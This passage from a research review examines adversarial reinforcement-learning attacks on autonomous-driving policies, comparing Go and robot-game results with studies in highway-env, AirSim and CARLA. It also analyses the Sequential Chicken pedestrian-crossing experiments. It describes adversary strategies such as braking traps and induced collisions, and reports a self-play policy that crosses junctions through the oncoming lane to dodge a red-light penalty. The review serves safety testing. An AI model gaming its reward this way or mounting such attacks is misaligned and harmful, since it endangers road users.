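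Sensor noise adds another kind of uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues excluded by giving every car perfect information. Noise could ruin an attack that depends on an exact pose or moment. It could also cause errors that have no counterpart in Go.

Timing matters in driving because road users don't take turns. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) includes a model in which the pedestrian decides first and the car responds. The pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross one lane and compares this with the time the car will take to arrive. If the car in the crossing example sees that the pedestrian has already committed to going, its best reply is to yield, so moving first is an advantage. But a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly.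 Within that distance it can no longer stop in time, so it has already committed to going. Both sides can change their speed as they approach, so they are partly competing over who commits first. A single choice between going and yielding cannot represent this competition, but models such as Sequential Chicken can, because they divide the approach into many small decisions.

The number of players also varies. If 1% of pedestrians step out regardless of what the car does, the car should go when one pedestrian is waiting. When six are waiting, the chance that at least one steps out is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, and the car should yield. Game theory also gives weaker guarantees when there are more than two players. Ganzfried points out that equilibrium and maximin strategies can then differ, even in a zero-sum game.

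### What an attack costs and how to practise it

A pedestrian who provokes a crash may die, while an adversary in a game risks only losing the game. This is the strongest reason to doubt that people will use the kinds of moves that work in games, even if they are physically able to make them. The danger deters people least when the car is most cautious, because a pedestrian who is sure that a car will stop takes little risk by stepping out.

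The law can also change road users' incentives. In another model by Michieli and Badia, a cyclist rides over a crossing because autonomous cars always stop. They then add a fine for crossing and make the cyclist partly liable for any accident. Riding past a stopped car is now worth 5 to the cyclist, and waiting is worth 15. The only equilibrium is for the cyclist to yield and the car to go. Michieli and Badia invented these values and assumed that the fine is certain, which it rarely would be on a real street.

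An attacker might also avoid the danger by making the car hit something else. Behzadan and Munir's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* includes such "induced" collisions among the possible aims of an adversarial car. They also propose measuring the damage to the adversary's own car, since an attack that does more damage to the attacker is less of a threat. Their experiments tested only direct collisions.

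Those experiments suggest how much practice an attack might take. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the adversary needed about 470 training episodes against a driver that planned with a model of the road, and about 890 against one that had learned by trial and error. That is few for reinforcement learning, but a person who tried to cause hundreds of collisions with real robotaxis would be hurt or arrested long before reaching that number.

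The driving software being attacked also changes. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, which it carried out with a software update, because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Such an update could make an attacker's practice useless, although defended Go programs kept losing to new versions of old attacks.

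Some attacks need hardly any practice. Pelrine learned to beat KataGo from a few game records, and anyone who has watched robotaxis stop for pedestrians already knows how to delay one. The easiest attack therefore usually does no more than delay the car. Causing a crash would take more skill and put the attacker in more danger.

### The case for simple environments

The game experiments were still reasonable, because the zero-sum restriction let Gleave and colleagues treat a loss as evidence of a flaw in the victim. In a driving simulator, they would have had to judge for each crash whether a better driver could have prevented it and whether the adversary had a believable reason to cause it.

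Games are also quick and easy to repeat. Researchers can play a thousand games under one condition, then play a thousand more with the victim unable to see its opponent. Ordinary driving produces failures far too slowly for this. Chen and colleagues calculate from US figures for 2018 that there was one police-reported crash for every 480,000 miles driven and one fatal crash for every 96 million.

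A single counterexample, even from an artificial setting, is also enough to refute a general claim. Suppose a manufacturer argued that its car must be safe from hostile pedestrians because the car had trained against millions of simulated ones and almost never failed. That follows only if training against many opponents and a very good average record together guarantee robustness. KataGo had both and was not robust. The car might still be safe, but the manufacturer would need a different argument.

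Finally, real systems could be easier to attack than the ones in games. Gleave and colleagues infer from the blinded runner's success against its adversary that extra information helps a trained policy in ordinary conditions but gives an adversary more to manipulate. An ideal reasoner would not face this trade-off, because it could ignore any information that did not help. A car's cameras and other sensors supply far more numbers than a list of joint positions. But a pedestrian affects only some of them, so a car could be either harder or easier to attack than a simulated robot.

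## Do attacks from simple environments still work in driving simulators?

An attack from a simple environment can carry over to a driving simulator if the same training method produces a successful adversary there, or if the adversary trained in the simple environment can itself beat a simulated car. Almost all the evidence is about reusing the method. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made the closest comparison by running one method in both a particle world and AirSim, Microsoft's three-dimensional vehicle simulator.

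### One method in two environments

The victim in Wachi's paper follows fixed rules, as most software in practical use did at the time. The adversaries are neural networks that control the other agents, and they are meant to help developers find where the rules fail.

An adversary that wants only a crash will ram the victim, which tells the developers nothing useful. Wachi therefore gives each adversary a goal of its own, such as reaching a destination quickly and without a collision. At time step t, adversary i receives

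rᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) + α · aᵢ(t)

where p is the personal reward for pursuing that goal, a is the adversarial reward, and α sets how much the attack matters. Ramming costs the adversary personal reward, so training favours attacks that leave it unharmed. Chen and colleagues' penalty for breaking traffic laws had a similar purpose.

When a test has several adversaries, only one may have caused the failure. To find out, Wachi's program replays the failed episode with each adversary alone, then with pairs of those that could not cause the failure alone. It can go on to larger groups, but the number of replays grows fast. Ten adversaries could need 10 replays with single adversaries, 45 with pairs and 120 with groups of three. Wachi argues that small groups are enough in practice because most accidents involve few cars.

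The victim either fails or doesn't, so the adversary gets only one piece of feedback per episode. The program spreads this reward over the episode in proportion to

g = exp(−c · d)

where d is the distance between adversary and victim and c is a constant. In the particle world c was 2, so a moment at distance 0.1 had a weight of 0.82 and a moment at distance 1 had a weight of 0.14. This assumes that whatever caused the failure happened at close range. An adversary that set a trap from far away would get little credit for it.

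A good victim also rarely fails at first, so the adversary's training data would contain far more of the victim's successes than its failures. Wachi stores successes and failures separately and draws a set share of each training batch from the failures. In the particle world, this share was half at first and three quarters after 2,500 episodes.

In the particle world, the victim takes the shortest path to a goal, keeps its distance from nearby agents, and fails if it touches another agent or a wall. In AirSim, it follows a path that a human driver demonstrated along a two-lane, one-way coastal road and keeps its distance from other cars. The adversaries in AirSim try to make it crash or arrive very late.

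The table shows how often the victim and a single adversary failed, as percentages of 1,000 test episodes. Each row covers a different way of training the adversary.

| Training | Particle world: victim | Particle world: adversary | AirSim: victim | AirSim: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal only | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Attack only | 98.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Own goal and attack | 8.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
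| The same, with separate storage | 11.4 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Own goal and attack, with reward spread over time | 60.8 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, with replays | 79.6 | 1.0 | 65.6 | 2.0 |
| Full method | 95.6 | 1.0 | 78.1 | 2.8 |

The adversary with no goal of its own made the victim fail about equally often in both environments, because it rammed the victim, and ramming does not depend on a weakness in the victim. However, this adversary also failed in 98% of episodes. The full method made the victim fail in 95.6% of episodes in the particle world and 78.1% in AirSim, and its adversary failed about as rarely as one that was not attacking. In one AirSim episode, the victim drove into a rock while the adversary touched nothing, much as the runner in You Shall Not Pass fell over without contact.

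The particle world was also a good guide to which parts of the method matter. The seven versions rank in the same order in both environments, and spreading the reward over time makes the largest difference in each. Oddly, the replays add about 20 points in both environments, even though with a single adversary there is no other adversary to rule out. Wachi reports one figure for each version and not how much training runs differ, so chance may explain some of the differences.

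The fall from 95.6% to 78.1% can't be attributed to realism alone, because the two victims also follow different rules and have different tasks, and the AirSim adversaries had larger networks. The AirSim test also leaves out much of what makes a street harder than a particle world. Every agent received the true positions of the others, so no victim had to recognize anything in a camera image, and the road had no pedestrians or traffic signs. Wachi names all three as future work. AirSim mainly added the physics of a moving car, and the attack remained mostly effective.

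Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) had a similar aim in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the flat simulator highway-env. Their adversary earns 1 if only the victim crashes, 0.5 if both do, and −1 if only the adversary does. But they report the victim's total reward, which also depends on its speed and lane, so their results do not show how many more crashes the adversary caused.

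### Bystanders as adversaries

Wachi's adversaries try to make the victim fail while pursuing goals of their own on the same road. Peng and colleagues tested whether agents that take no part in the victim's task could also make it fail. They used StarCraft II, a war game in which the victims fight computer-controlled units, and had the adversaries control neutral units that neither side is fighting. On four maps, the adversaries cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 percentage points, in one case from 95% to 8%.

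The attack also worked in highway-env, but less evenly. The paper's introduction reports that it reduced the victim's success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The results table shows slightly larger drops, from 100% to 12% on the highway and from 72% to 28% at the intersection. In both sets of figures, the drop at the intersection was about half as large. Part of the reason is that the intersection victim already failed 28% of the time without an attack. The attack eliminated 61% of the victim's wins at the intersection and 88% on the highway.

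A bystander is also harder to define on a road. A neutral StarCraft unit can stay out of the fighting, but other drivers have to account for a car in the next lane wherever it is going. The traffic result is therefore closer to an attack by an ordinary adversarial car than the StarCraft results are.

Peng and colleagues also tried the kind of reward that Gleave and colleagues had used in the robot games. On the highway, it lowered the victims' win rate by about 25 points, while their own reward lowered it by about 90. At the intersection, the drops were 30 and 45 points. Peng and colleagues' reward counts specific kinds of failure, such as damage and delay, and a neural network estimates it from what the adversaries can see, since no driver can see the whole road. Adversarial policies therefore still worked in traffic, but they worked less well with the robot-game reward than with the new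 one.

Peng and colleagues tested defences, with mixed results. On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims raised their win rate from 0 to 80% under attack but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack. At the intersection, a defence against tampered observations raised the victim's win rate from 28% to 44% under attack and from 72% to 82% without one. The researchers still count this defence as a failure.

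### Victims that drive by camera

None of these victims had to interpret an image. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) criticize earlier work for testing rule-based drivers and giving them complete information. Their victims are two neural networks that drive in CARLA using 84-by-84-pixel camera images. Both cars cross a T-junction while an adversarial car turns left. The adversary trained against one victim for 101 episodes and then faced both.

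One reward for the adversary encouraged both collisions and driving off the road, while another encouraged only driving off the road. The second reward led to more collisions between the victims and other cars. Without an adversary, neither victim hit another car. With the adversary given the second reward, the victims' collision rates with other cars rose to 0.55 and 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the adversary given the first, they rose to only 0.19 and 0.10.

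The off-road adversary spent much of its time swerving off the junction, and the victims crashed into each other as well as into it. This resembles the robot blocker that won by lying on the ground. But unlike Gleave and colleagues, Sharif and Marijan did not hide the adversary from its victims, so it may have confused them or simply been in their way.

The victims were also weak drivers. One left its lane at a rate of 0.28 with no adversary present. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella object in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* that the victims had trained without a third car at the junction, so adding one would make collisions much more likely, and that Sharif and Marijan had no baseline to compare the adversary with. A car that drove at random might have caused many of the same crashes.

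### Comparisons with random traffic and ordinary tests

Doreste and colleagues made such a comparison in highway-env, on a two-lane road where the victim drove behind the adversary. The victim had already learned to follow another car. The adversary started as a copy of the victim's network, so it could already drive. It earned reward for driving well, closing the gap and causing a collision. Each episode ended if the victim overtook, so the adversary could not win by ramming it from behind.

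The trained adversaries caused a collision in 95% of episodes on average, compared with 39% for a lead car that chose its actions at random. Training clearly helped, but the random car still succeeded far more often than random opponents did in most of the robot games. The starting positions probably explain much of the random car's collision rate. The cars began 0.5 to 2 metres apart at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and at 25 metres per second a car covers 2 metres in 0.08 seconds.

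After further training against the adversary, the victim had no collisions because it learned to slow to the minimum speed of 20 metres per second. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a slower driver. They did not train a new adversary against the retrained victim, a test that defended versions of KataGo repeatedly failed.

Retraining can also make a driver worse. The rates at which Sharif and Marijan's victims collided with other cars fell to 0.08 and 0.07 after retraining against the off-road adversary, but rose to 0.26 and 0.39 after retraining against the collision-seeking adversary. A likely reason, given in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), is that a driving policy learns nothing about avoiding accidents from unavoidable collisions and may only become overcautious.

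The random baseline matters even more in a study of a stronger victim. Haq and colleagues had reported that a tester trained by reinforcement learning found more kinds of failure than random testing. Their victim was TransFuser, which drives from camera and laser data and ranked highest on the CARLA leaderboard at the time. The tester controlled the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found no such advantage. By default, the original code did not use the simulator's collision sensors during random testing, so it missed many crashes. With the sensors on, the trained tester and the random one caused almost the same number of violations per four-hour run: 6.15 and 6.20 on a straight road, 16.35 and 15.35 on a left turn, and 5.45 and 5.30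 on a right turn. The trained tester stored what it learned in a table with a row for each exact state, and it rarely met the same state twice, so it had little chance to learn.

Giamattei and colleagues then built a better tester, which used a neural network instead of the table and aimed only to make TransFuser hit the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes but fewer on the left turn, where it learned to collect the reward for staying close to TransFuser without causing a crash. In most of the failures they examined, the car in front had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser drove into it. Random traffic also exposes this serious fault.

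An adversary is more useful when ordinary tests find nothing. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested two neural networks that follow a lead car on a motorway, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had driven for ten hours in simulation without a collision, behind a lead car that made scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation network looked safer on the other measures in those tests.

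Kuutti and colleagues then let an adversary control the lead car. It could brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared and had to stay within a set speed range, so a human driver could have made any of its individual moves. In 50,000 episodes against each network, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the other. In one strategy, the adversary sped up and slowed down until the car behind was accelerating hard to catch up, and then braked. The imitation network kept accelerating whenever it was more than two seconds behind, even if the car ahead was braking.

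This is the clearest success among the driving experiments. The adversary's abilities were plausible, the follower would normally be to blame for the crash, and the result was the opposite of what the ordinary tests had shown. But the attack's success depended heavily on the victim, as the other network had no collisions when the lead car stayed within the speeds both networks had trained on.

### Moving a trained adversary

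In all these experiments, the researchers trained the adversary in the environment where they tested it. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, tested how well a trained adversary works in environments it wasn't trained in. They started with a chase in a grid world, where the victim follows a hand-written rule for running away. An adversary trained on a 4×4 grid caught the victim from 68% of starting positions. It did as well on a 5×5 grid (70%), and it caught faster and slower victims about as often. On a 10×10 grid it caught the victim from only 9% of starting positions, although a random adversary did so from just 0.3%.

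Changing only the grid's size eliminated most of the attack's effect. The larger grid may have given the victim more room to escape, but the adversary had also never seen most of the positions.

Qin and colleagues also prove a condition under which an attack is certain to carry over. Suppose the attack breaks a safety rule by a margin τ in one system. A second system resembles the first so closely that the quantities in the rule never differ by more than ε. The attack then works in the second system too if

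ε < τ.

For example, one of the paper's rules requires the front bumpers of two cars to stay at least 4.7 metres apart, slightly more than a car's length. If an adversary reduces this distance to 4.2 metres, τ is 0.5 metres. The guarantee then covers only simulators in which the distance stays within half a metre of the original throughout the run. Differences in braking can easily change the distance by more than that. A car travelling at 25 metres per second stops in 44.6 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but needs 48.1 metres if it brakes at 6.5. An attack can still succeed without the guarantee, but the condition shows why attacks that only just work are the least likely to work in a different simulator.

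The grid-world adversary was never tested in a driving simulator. For their tests in CARLA, Qin and colleagues trained new adversaries against hand-written controllers. A lead car caused a car with adaptive cruise control to break its distance rule in about 55% of episodes, and a merging car caused a collision in 71% to 76%, depending on how long it trained. Each cruise-control episode took about 30 seconds to run, which helps explain why researchers would like to do most of the training in faster environments.

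*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a method in which an adversary first searches for failures in a crude, fast simulator, and each failure then becomes a starting point for training in a detailed one. This training begins just before the recorded crash and moves the start back step by step, so the adversary has to learn only a little at a time. Some of the crude simulator's failures are spurious, meaning that they exist only because that simulator is inaccurate, and the method rejects them with little computation. In other cases the recorded failure was so unlike any failure in the detailed simulator that the search found nothing early on, and the researchers had to allow more training. Attacks found in a simple environment can therefore save time, but someone still has to check and adapt each one.

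### Newer driving policies

Work from 2026 uses stronger victims and examines the adversary's behavior more closely. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) attacks Plan-R1, a program that plans a car's path, with one or two learned adversaries. In one example, two adversarial cars narrow the victim's space until it crashes or nearly crashes. The attack mainly reduces the victim's progress and time to collision, and hardly changes its compliance with traffic rules. *WorldOcc* (2026) reports that its adversarial cars threaten the victim more than scripted aggressive drivers do, but leave the road and endanger other vehicles about as often. Both results suggest that attacks on current planners do not depend on wild driving.

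The result still depends heavily on the victim. *Teach-to-Crash* used the same test generator in CARLA against the simulator's built-in autopilot and against a driver trained on data. By the paper's own measure, about 40% of the autopilot's collisions were avoidable, compared with 84% of the learned driver's.

Some recent driving policies learned by self-play, as KataGo did, and may have a similar weakness. *CounterPlay* (2026) examines a policy that had practised for 100 billion steps. The policy still collided or nearly stopped when traffic behaved in unfamiliar ways, although most of that traffic was not trying to make it fail. *CounterPlay* attributes this to the policy having met only copies of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect something similar about KataGo. Further training on its own failures, along with other driving styles, improved the policy's performance in all eight kinds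 of traffic tested.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes more basic faults. Its policies do not reliably yield at stop lines or crosswalks, and some cross a junction through the oncoming lane because this avoids the penalty for running a red light. Testers can find a car that ignores crosswalks without training an adversary. The researchers hope to use such a policy to drive in Tartu, Estonia, and say that it must first train with hidden road users and detection errors.

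### One change at a time

These experiments cover rule-based and learned victims, true positions and camera images, single and multiple adversaries, and at least four driving simulators. But from one study to the next, most of these changed at the same time. If an attack works 95% of the time in highway-env and 55% of the time in CARLA, the difference could come from the simulator, the victim, the adversary's reward or the starting distance between the cars.

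A cleaner experiment would keep the same car and trained adversary and change only what the car can observe. The car would first receive the true positions of other road users, then estimate them from camera images. Any change in the failure rate would be due to perception. The researchers would then train a new adversary against the camera version. They could test the effect of physics the same way, by replacing a simple model of the car's motion with a detailed one. CARLA already supplies both true positions and camera images, so the perception test would need no new simulator.

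Other conditions hardly varied. The adversaries could nearly always practise against the exact victim they would later face, and most of these adversaries were cars. Giamattei and colleagues included a pedestrian, but the original trained tester made TransFuser hit the pedestrian no more often than random testing did.

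## What happens when a crossing game moves from a board to a real vehicle?

Nearly all the road users in the driving experiments so far were simulated, but people have been playing Sequential Chicken, a game in which two road users compete for a crossing, since 2018. Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln and their colleagues have studied it at a table, on a grid drawn on a floor, with people walking freely, in virtual reality and in front of a real automated vehicle. Nobody trained an adversary in these studies, but they show how the results of one game change as its setting becomes more realistic.

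The game Sequential Chicken grew out of the freezing robot problem, a name that dates back to Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on robots in dense crowds. If a vehicle stops whenever someone is in its way, people learn that they can always go first, and on a busy street the vehicle may hardly move. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, agrees that a vehicle programmed always to yield would not be practical. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* and concluded that if road users can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both must include some chance of a collision, because otherwise the pedestrian has no reason to wait.

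### The rules, and a small board solved by hand

Two paths cross at right angles, and each is divided into squares. On every turn, both players choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or signal. Moving slowly takes longer, and a crash gives both players a fixed penalty. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measures that penalty in seconds, so a penalty of 100 makes a crash as bad as a 100-second delay.

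The earlier crossing example had a single decision, whereas here each pair of moves leads to another game. If the car is y squares from the crossing and the pedestrian x squares, the value of their position is

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2).

The value is each player's expected payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that two-by-two game. Both players always move forward, so the chain of games must end, and one can solve it by working outwards from the crossing. When the players are level, the game has more than one equilibrium, as in the earlier example, and the model uses the one in which both choose at random with the same probabilities.

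Suppose a turn lasts one second and a crash carries a 3-second penalty. Each slow move adds half a second, the time needed to cover one square at full speed. As in Soni and Fox, a crash happens when both players are on square 0 or 1 at the end of a turn. Two squares are used because a fast player could jump over a single one.

- **Two squares away.** Every move puts both players on square 0 or 1, so they crash and lose 3 seconds each.
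- **Three squares away.** If both go fast, they crash at once, and if both slow down, they crash on the next turn. If only one slows, the other passes safely and the slow one loses 0.5 seconds. Let s be the chance that the other player slows. Going fast then costs 3(1 − s) on average, and slowing costs 0.5 + 3s. These are equal when s = 0.42, and each player expects to lose 1.75 seconds.
- **Four squares away.** If both go fast, they reach the hopeless position two squares away and lose 3. If both slow, they lose 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25. If only one slows, that player must slow again on the next turn to avoid a crash, and loses 1 second in all. Setting 3(1 − s) = 1(1 − s) + 2.25s gives s = 0.47.

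The same steps give the chance of slowing further out, and for a larger penalty:

| Squares from the crossing | Chance of slowing, 3-second penalty | Chance of slowing, 100-second penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 37% | 59% |
| 4 | 47% | 66% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |

With the small penalty, players six squares away usually keep going and become more likely to slow as they approach. With the large penalty, they slow more often than not at that distance, and the chance of slowing falls to about 25% only at 14 squares. A researcher can therefore estimate the penalty from the distance at which people begin to give way. Players who start level and only six squares away also crash often, in 23% of games with the small penalty and 13% with the large one.

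### From a table to a virtual street

To fit the model, the researchers try many values for how much players want to avoid a crash and how much they want to save time, looking for those that make the players' actual moves most probable. They usually allow for some random moves. The table converts the results into seconds where possible.

| Setting | People | Data used | Fitted cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
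| Board game, 2018 | 16 | 48 games | about zero |
| Squares on a floor, 2018 | 18 | 45 games | two thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds |
| Free walking, 2020 | 18, of whom 12 at most gave usable data | 14 games | half a turn, or about 0.04 seconds |
| Virtual reality, 2021 | 11, 9 and 6 in three experiments | 55, 130 and 88 encounters | too large to measure |
| Real vehicle, 2026 | 27 | 572 moments of conflict in 540 crossings | 3 seconds |

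In the board game from *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), pairs of players sat at a table with cards marked 1 and 2. Both players started ten squares from the crossing and had instructions to avoid a collision but also to get across first. After three games, each pair played three more for chocolates. The first player across got two, the second got one, and neither got any after a crash. The chocolate games had more collisions. The fitted penalty for a crash was about zero, which is not very surprising because a crash between two counters hurts nobody.

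In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues then had people step along 0.4-metre squares on a floor, still using cards and taking a turn about every two seconds. The model fitted fairly well, with 11% of the moves treated as random. But people still behaved as if bumping into each other mattered less than losing one turn. The researchers suggest that participants felt safe in a laboratory, treated the game as a race, and minded bumping into another participant less than they would a stranger or a car.

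In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), pairs walked freely towards the crossing from 6 metres away. The researchers later divided the recorded paths into squares and turns. Their tracking system lost or confused so many paths that they could use only 14 of the 45 games. The fitted penalty for a crash was again a fraction of a turn, but a turn now lasted 0.09 seconds, so the penalty in seconds was about thirty times smaller than before. A later review from the same research programme, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), gives the laboratory figure as around 3 seconds, which matches neither conversion. The individual numbers are therefore unreliable, although all of them are far too low for a collision with a car.

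The result reversed in virtual reality. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, gave people headsets and asked them to cross a road as they would in everyday life. A virtual car that played Sequential Chicken approached from 40 metres away at 30 km/h. It could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped. In the first experiment, people crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters. They usually slowed soon after seeing the car, much earlier than was optimal under the model.

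The fitted penalty for a crash was 330 units, but the fitted value of time was zero, so the penalty cannot be converted into seconds. Camara and colleagues say that 330 may not be distinguishable from infinity with these data. An earlier paper, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019), appears to describe the same 55 encounters, but it counts nine crossings instead of six and sets the crash penalty at only 7.5 turns of 0.02 seconds, or 0.15 seconds.

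The other two virtual experiments give further reason to doubt the fit. In one, people faced the same car and crossed first in 9% of encounters. In the other, a smaller vehicle in a park slowed to 4 km/h, and people crossed first in 34%. Both experiments gave fitted values of 330 and zero. Camara and colleagues conclude that people had the same preferences in both places and crossed first more often in the park because the vehicle was slower. That is possible, but the fit could not distinguish 330 from infinity, so it could also have missed a real difference in preferences.

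### A real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second

Soni and Fox ran the first test with a physical automated vehicle, a small open-source single-seater. It tracked each pedestrian with a depth camera, estimated whether their paths would conflict, and chose between full and half speed every half second. The vehicle's own penalty for a crash was 100 seconds.

The vehicle had to be able to continue without yielding, but it could not be allowed to hit anyone. The researchers removed pedestrians from the images that its standard safety systems used, since those systems would otherwise have stopped or rerouted it. A passenger held down a handle and could cut the power by letting go. The firmware limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second (0.7 km/h). To match its speed, participants had to place one foot in every floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than normal.

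Each of the 27 participants made 20 crossings. The passenger started the vehicle closer the next time if the pedestrian had gone first, and farther away if the vehicle had, which kept the races close. Even so, only 572 of the 5,773 data points involved a conflict, meaning that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 150 of these conflicts (26%) and eventually went first in 57%.

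Among values from 2 seconds to a million, the model fitted best when it treated a crash as equivalent to losing 3 seconds. As people went from 4 metres to 1 metre from the crossing, they became more likely to slow, roughly as the model predicts. Closer than that, the model predicts they will slow about half the time, but they nearly always did. Soni and Fox consider this mismatch unimportant in practice because people seldom got that close without having slowed already.

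The shape of the model's prediction held for a real vehicle, at least over those 3 metres. This supports the theory only moderately, because many simpler rules would also make people more likely to give way as a vehicle gets closer, and Soni and Fox did not compare their model with any of them. The fit looks closer when they present the results as the cumulative chance of having yielded, but a cumulative chance can only rise as people approach. They have released the data so that others can try rival models.

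### Why only three seconds?

People would not accept a real collision with a car to save 3 seconds. The simplest explanation for the difference is speed. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 times as fast as this vehicle, which would probably not have injured anyone it touched.

Participants also knew that a passenger would stop the vehicle if they were in danger. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian later reported deliberately testing whether the passenger would react. These pedestrians said they would not have been so aggressive without this protection. As a substitute for injury, the instructions declared the pedestrian "dead" and the crossing a failure, but this is a mild punishment.

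Soni and Fox suggest that the fitted 3 seconds may partly represent discomfort at being close to the vehicle rather than a collision. The squares on the pedestrian's path were 0.2 metres long, so the two crash squares covered 0.4 metres, and a pedestrian could enter them without touching the vehicle. Smaller squares would separate near misses from contact, but they would also leave fewer conflicts to study. With very small squares and perfect knowledge of each other's positions, one side would always be slightly ahead and the other would let it pass.

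Another difficulty is that, in game theory, the pedestrian's chance of slowing depends on the car's penalty for a crash, as in the single-decision crossing. Soni and Fox had set that penalty at 100 seconds, which the printed instructions did not mention, but then fitted the pedestrians' behaviour as if both sides had the same penalty. If the penalties differ, the 3 seconds may not be the pedestrian's own valuation of a crash. A car with a 100-second penalty also slows readily, and after several crossings people may have noticed that it usually let them through.

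Instructions can also affect the fitted cost. A related simulator study, *Vehicle-pedestrian interactions at uncontrolled locations* (2022), found that instructions to participants matter in experiments of this kind. The board-game players were told to get across first, the people in virtual reality were told to behave as they would in everyday life, and the people in front of the real vehicle were told to complete 20 crossings.

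Each of these explanations could be partly true. The five studies cannot separate them because speed, instructions, opponent and square size all changed between settings. Repeating the 2026 experiment in virtual reality, with the same slow vehicle but no safety passenger, would test the effect of the passenger more directly.

A simulated pedestrian's behavior would depend heavily on which setting its crash penalty came from. A pedestrian with the board game's penalty would walk into cars to save a moment, while one with the penalty from virtual reality would almost always wait. None of the values, including the real vehicle's 3 seconds, is a safe estimate for a city street.

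### What a car could threaten instead

If the model is right, a car can't make progress without some way to make going first unpleasant for pedestrians. Deliberately hitting a few people is not acceptable, and *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* warns that the law might treat a programmed collision as premeditated. The review points out that the equations work equally well with a milder penalty imposed more often. It mentions horns and jets of water, but its main proposal is for the car to come close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. In the classification it uses, a person's intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres and their personal zone to 1.2 metres.

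The low cost that Soni and Fox found is at least compatible with this idea, because people did give way to a vehicle that was very unlikely to hurt them. But this happened at walking pace or less. A car that deliberately comes within a metre of someone at normal traffic speeds has little room for error. The review also notes that it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal.

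### Do people block driverless vehicles?

The best evidence in these papers comes from automated minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, and stopped for any obstacle. Camara and colleagues report that pedestrians and other drivers learned this and regularly pushed in front of the minibuses, some pedestrians "simply for fun" while commuters sat on board. According to the 2021 paper on virtual reality, people began stepping out intentionally after a few days, about once every three hours.

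That supports the premise of the freezing robot problem, that people notice when a vehicle always stops and some of them take advantage of this, but not the extreme version, in which every pedestrian goes first and the vehicle never moves. A minibus that loses a minute every three hours is annoying but still useful. Most people presumably waited out of habit or courtesy, or because they didn't trust the vehicle to stop, and the model includes none of these reasons.

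The evidence on robotaxis is weaker. The vandalism that Barmann reported shows that people do interfere with these cars, but one incident doesn't show how often. Robotaxis also stop when nobody is blocking them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that describes Waymo cars freezing together during a citywide power outage. The article also reports that, according to San Francisco officials, police are frequently called to help with stalled Waymo cars. A count of stopped cars would mix these failures with deliberate obstruction.

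Sequential Chicken predicts only some of this behaviour. Its players want to reach the other side and dislike losing time, so it explains why a pedestrian in a hurry would step out in front of a car that is sure to yield. It does not explain someone who stands in front of a minibus for fun, giving up their own time to delay it. To include that person, the model would have to reward the pedestrian for delaying the vehicle, as in the zero-sum games used to train adversaries, and let players stand still, which its rules exclude.

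A car also needs to respond differently to a pedestrian in a hurry than to someone who wants to stop it. The hurried pedestrian may wait if the car looks slightly less willing to yield, but someone who wants to stop the car can stay where they are, because a car with acceptable safety rules will not drive into them.

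## How should a simulated pedestrian behave?

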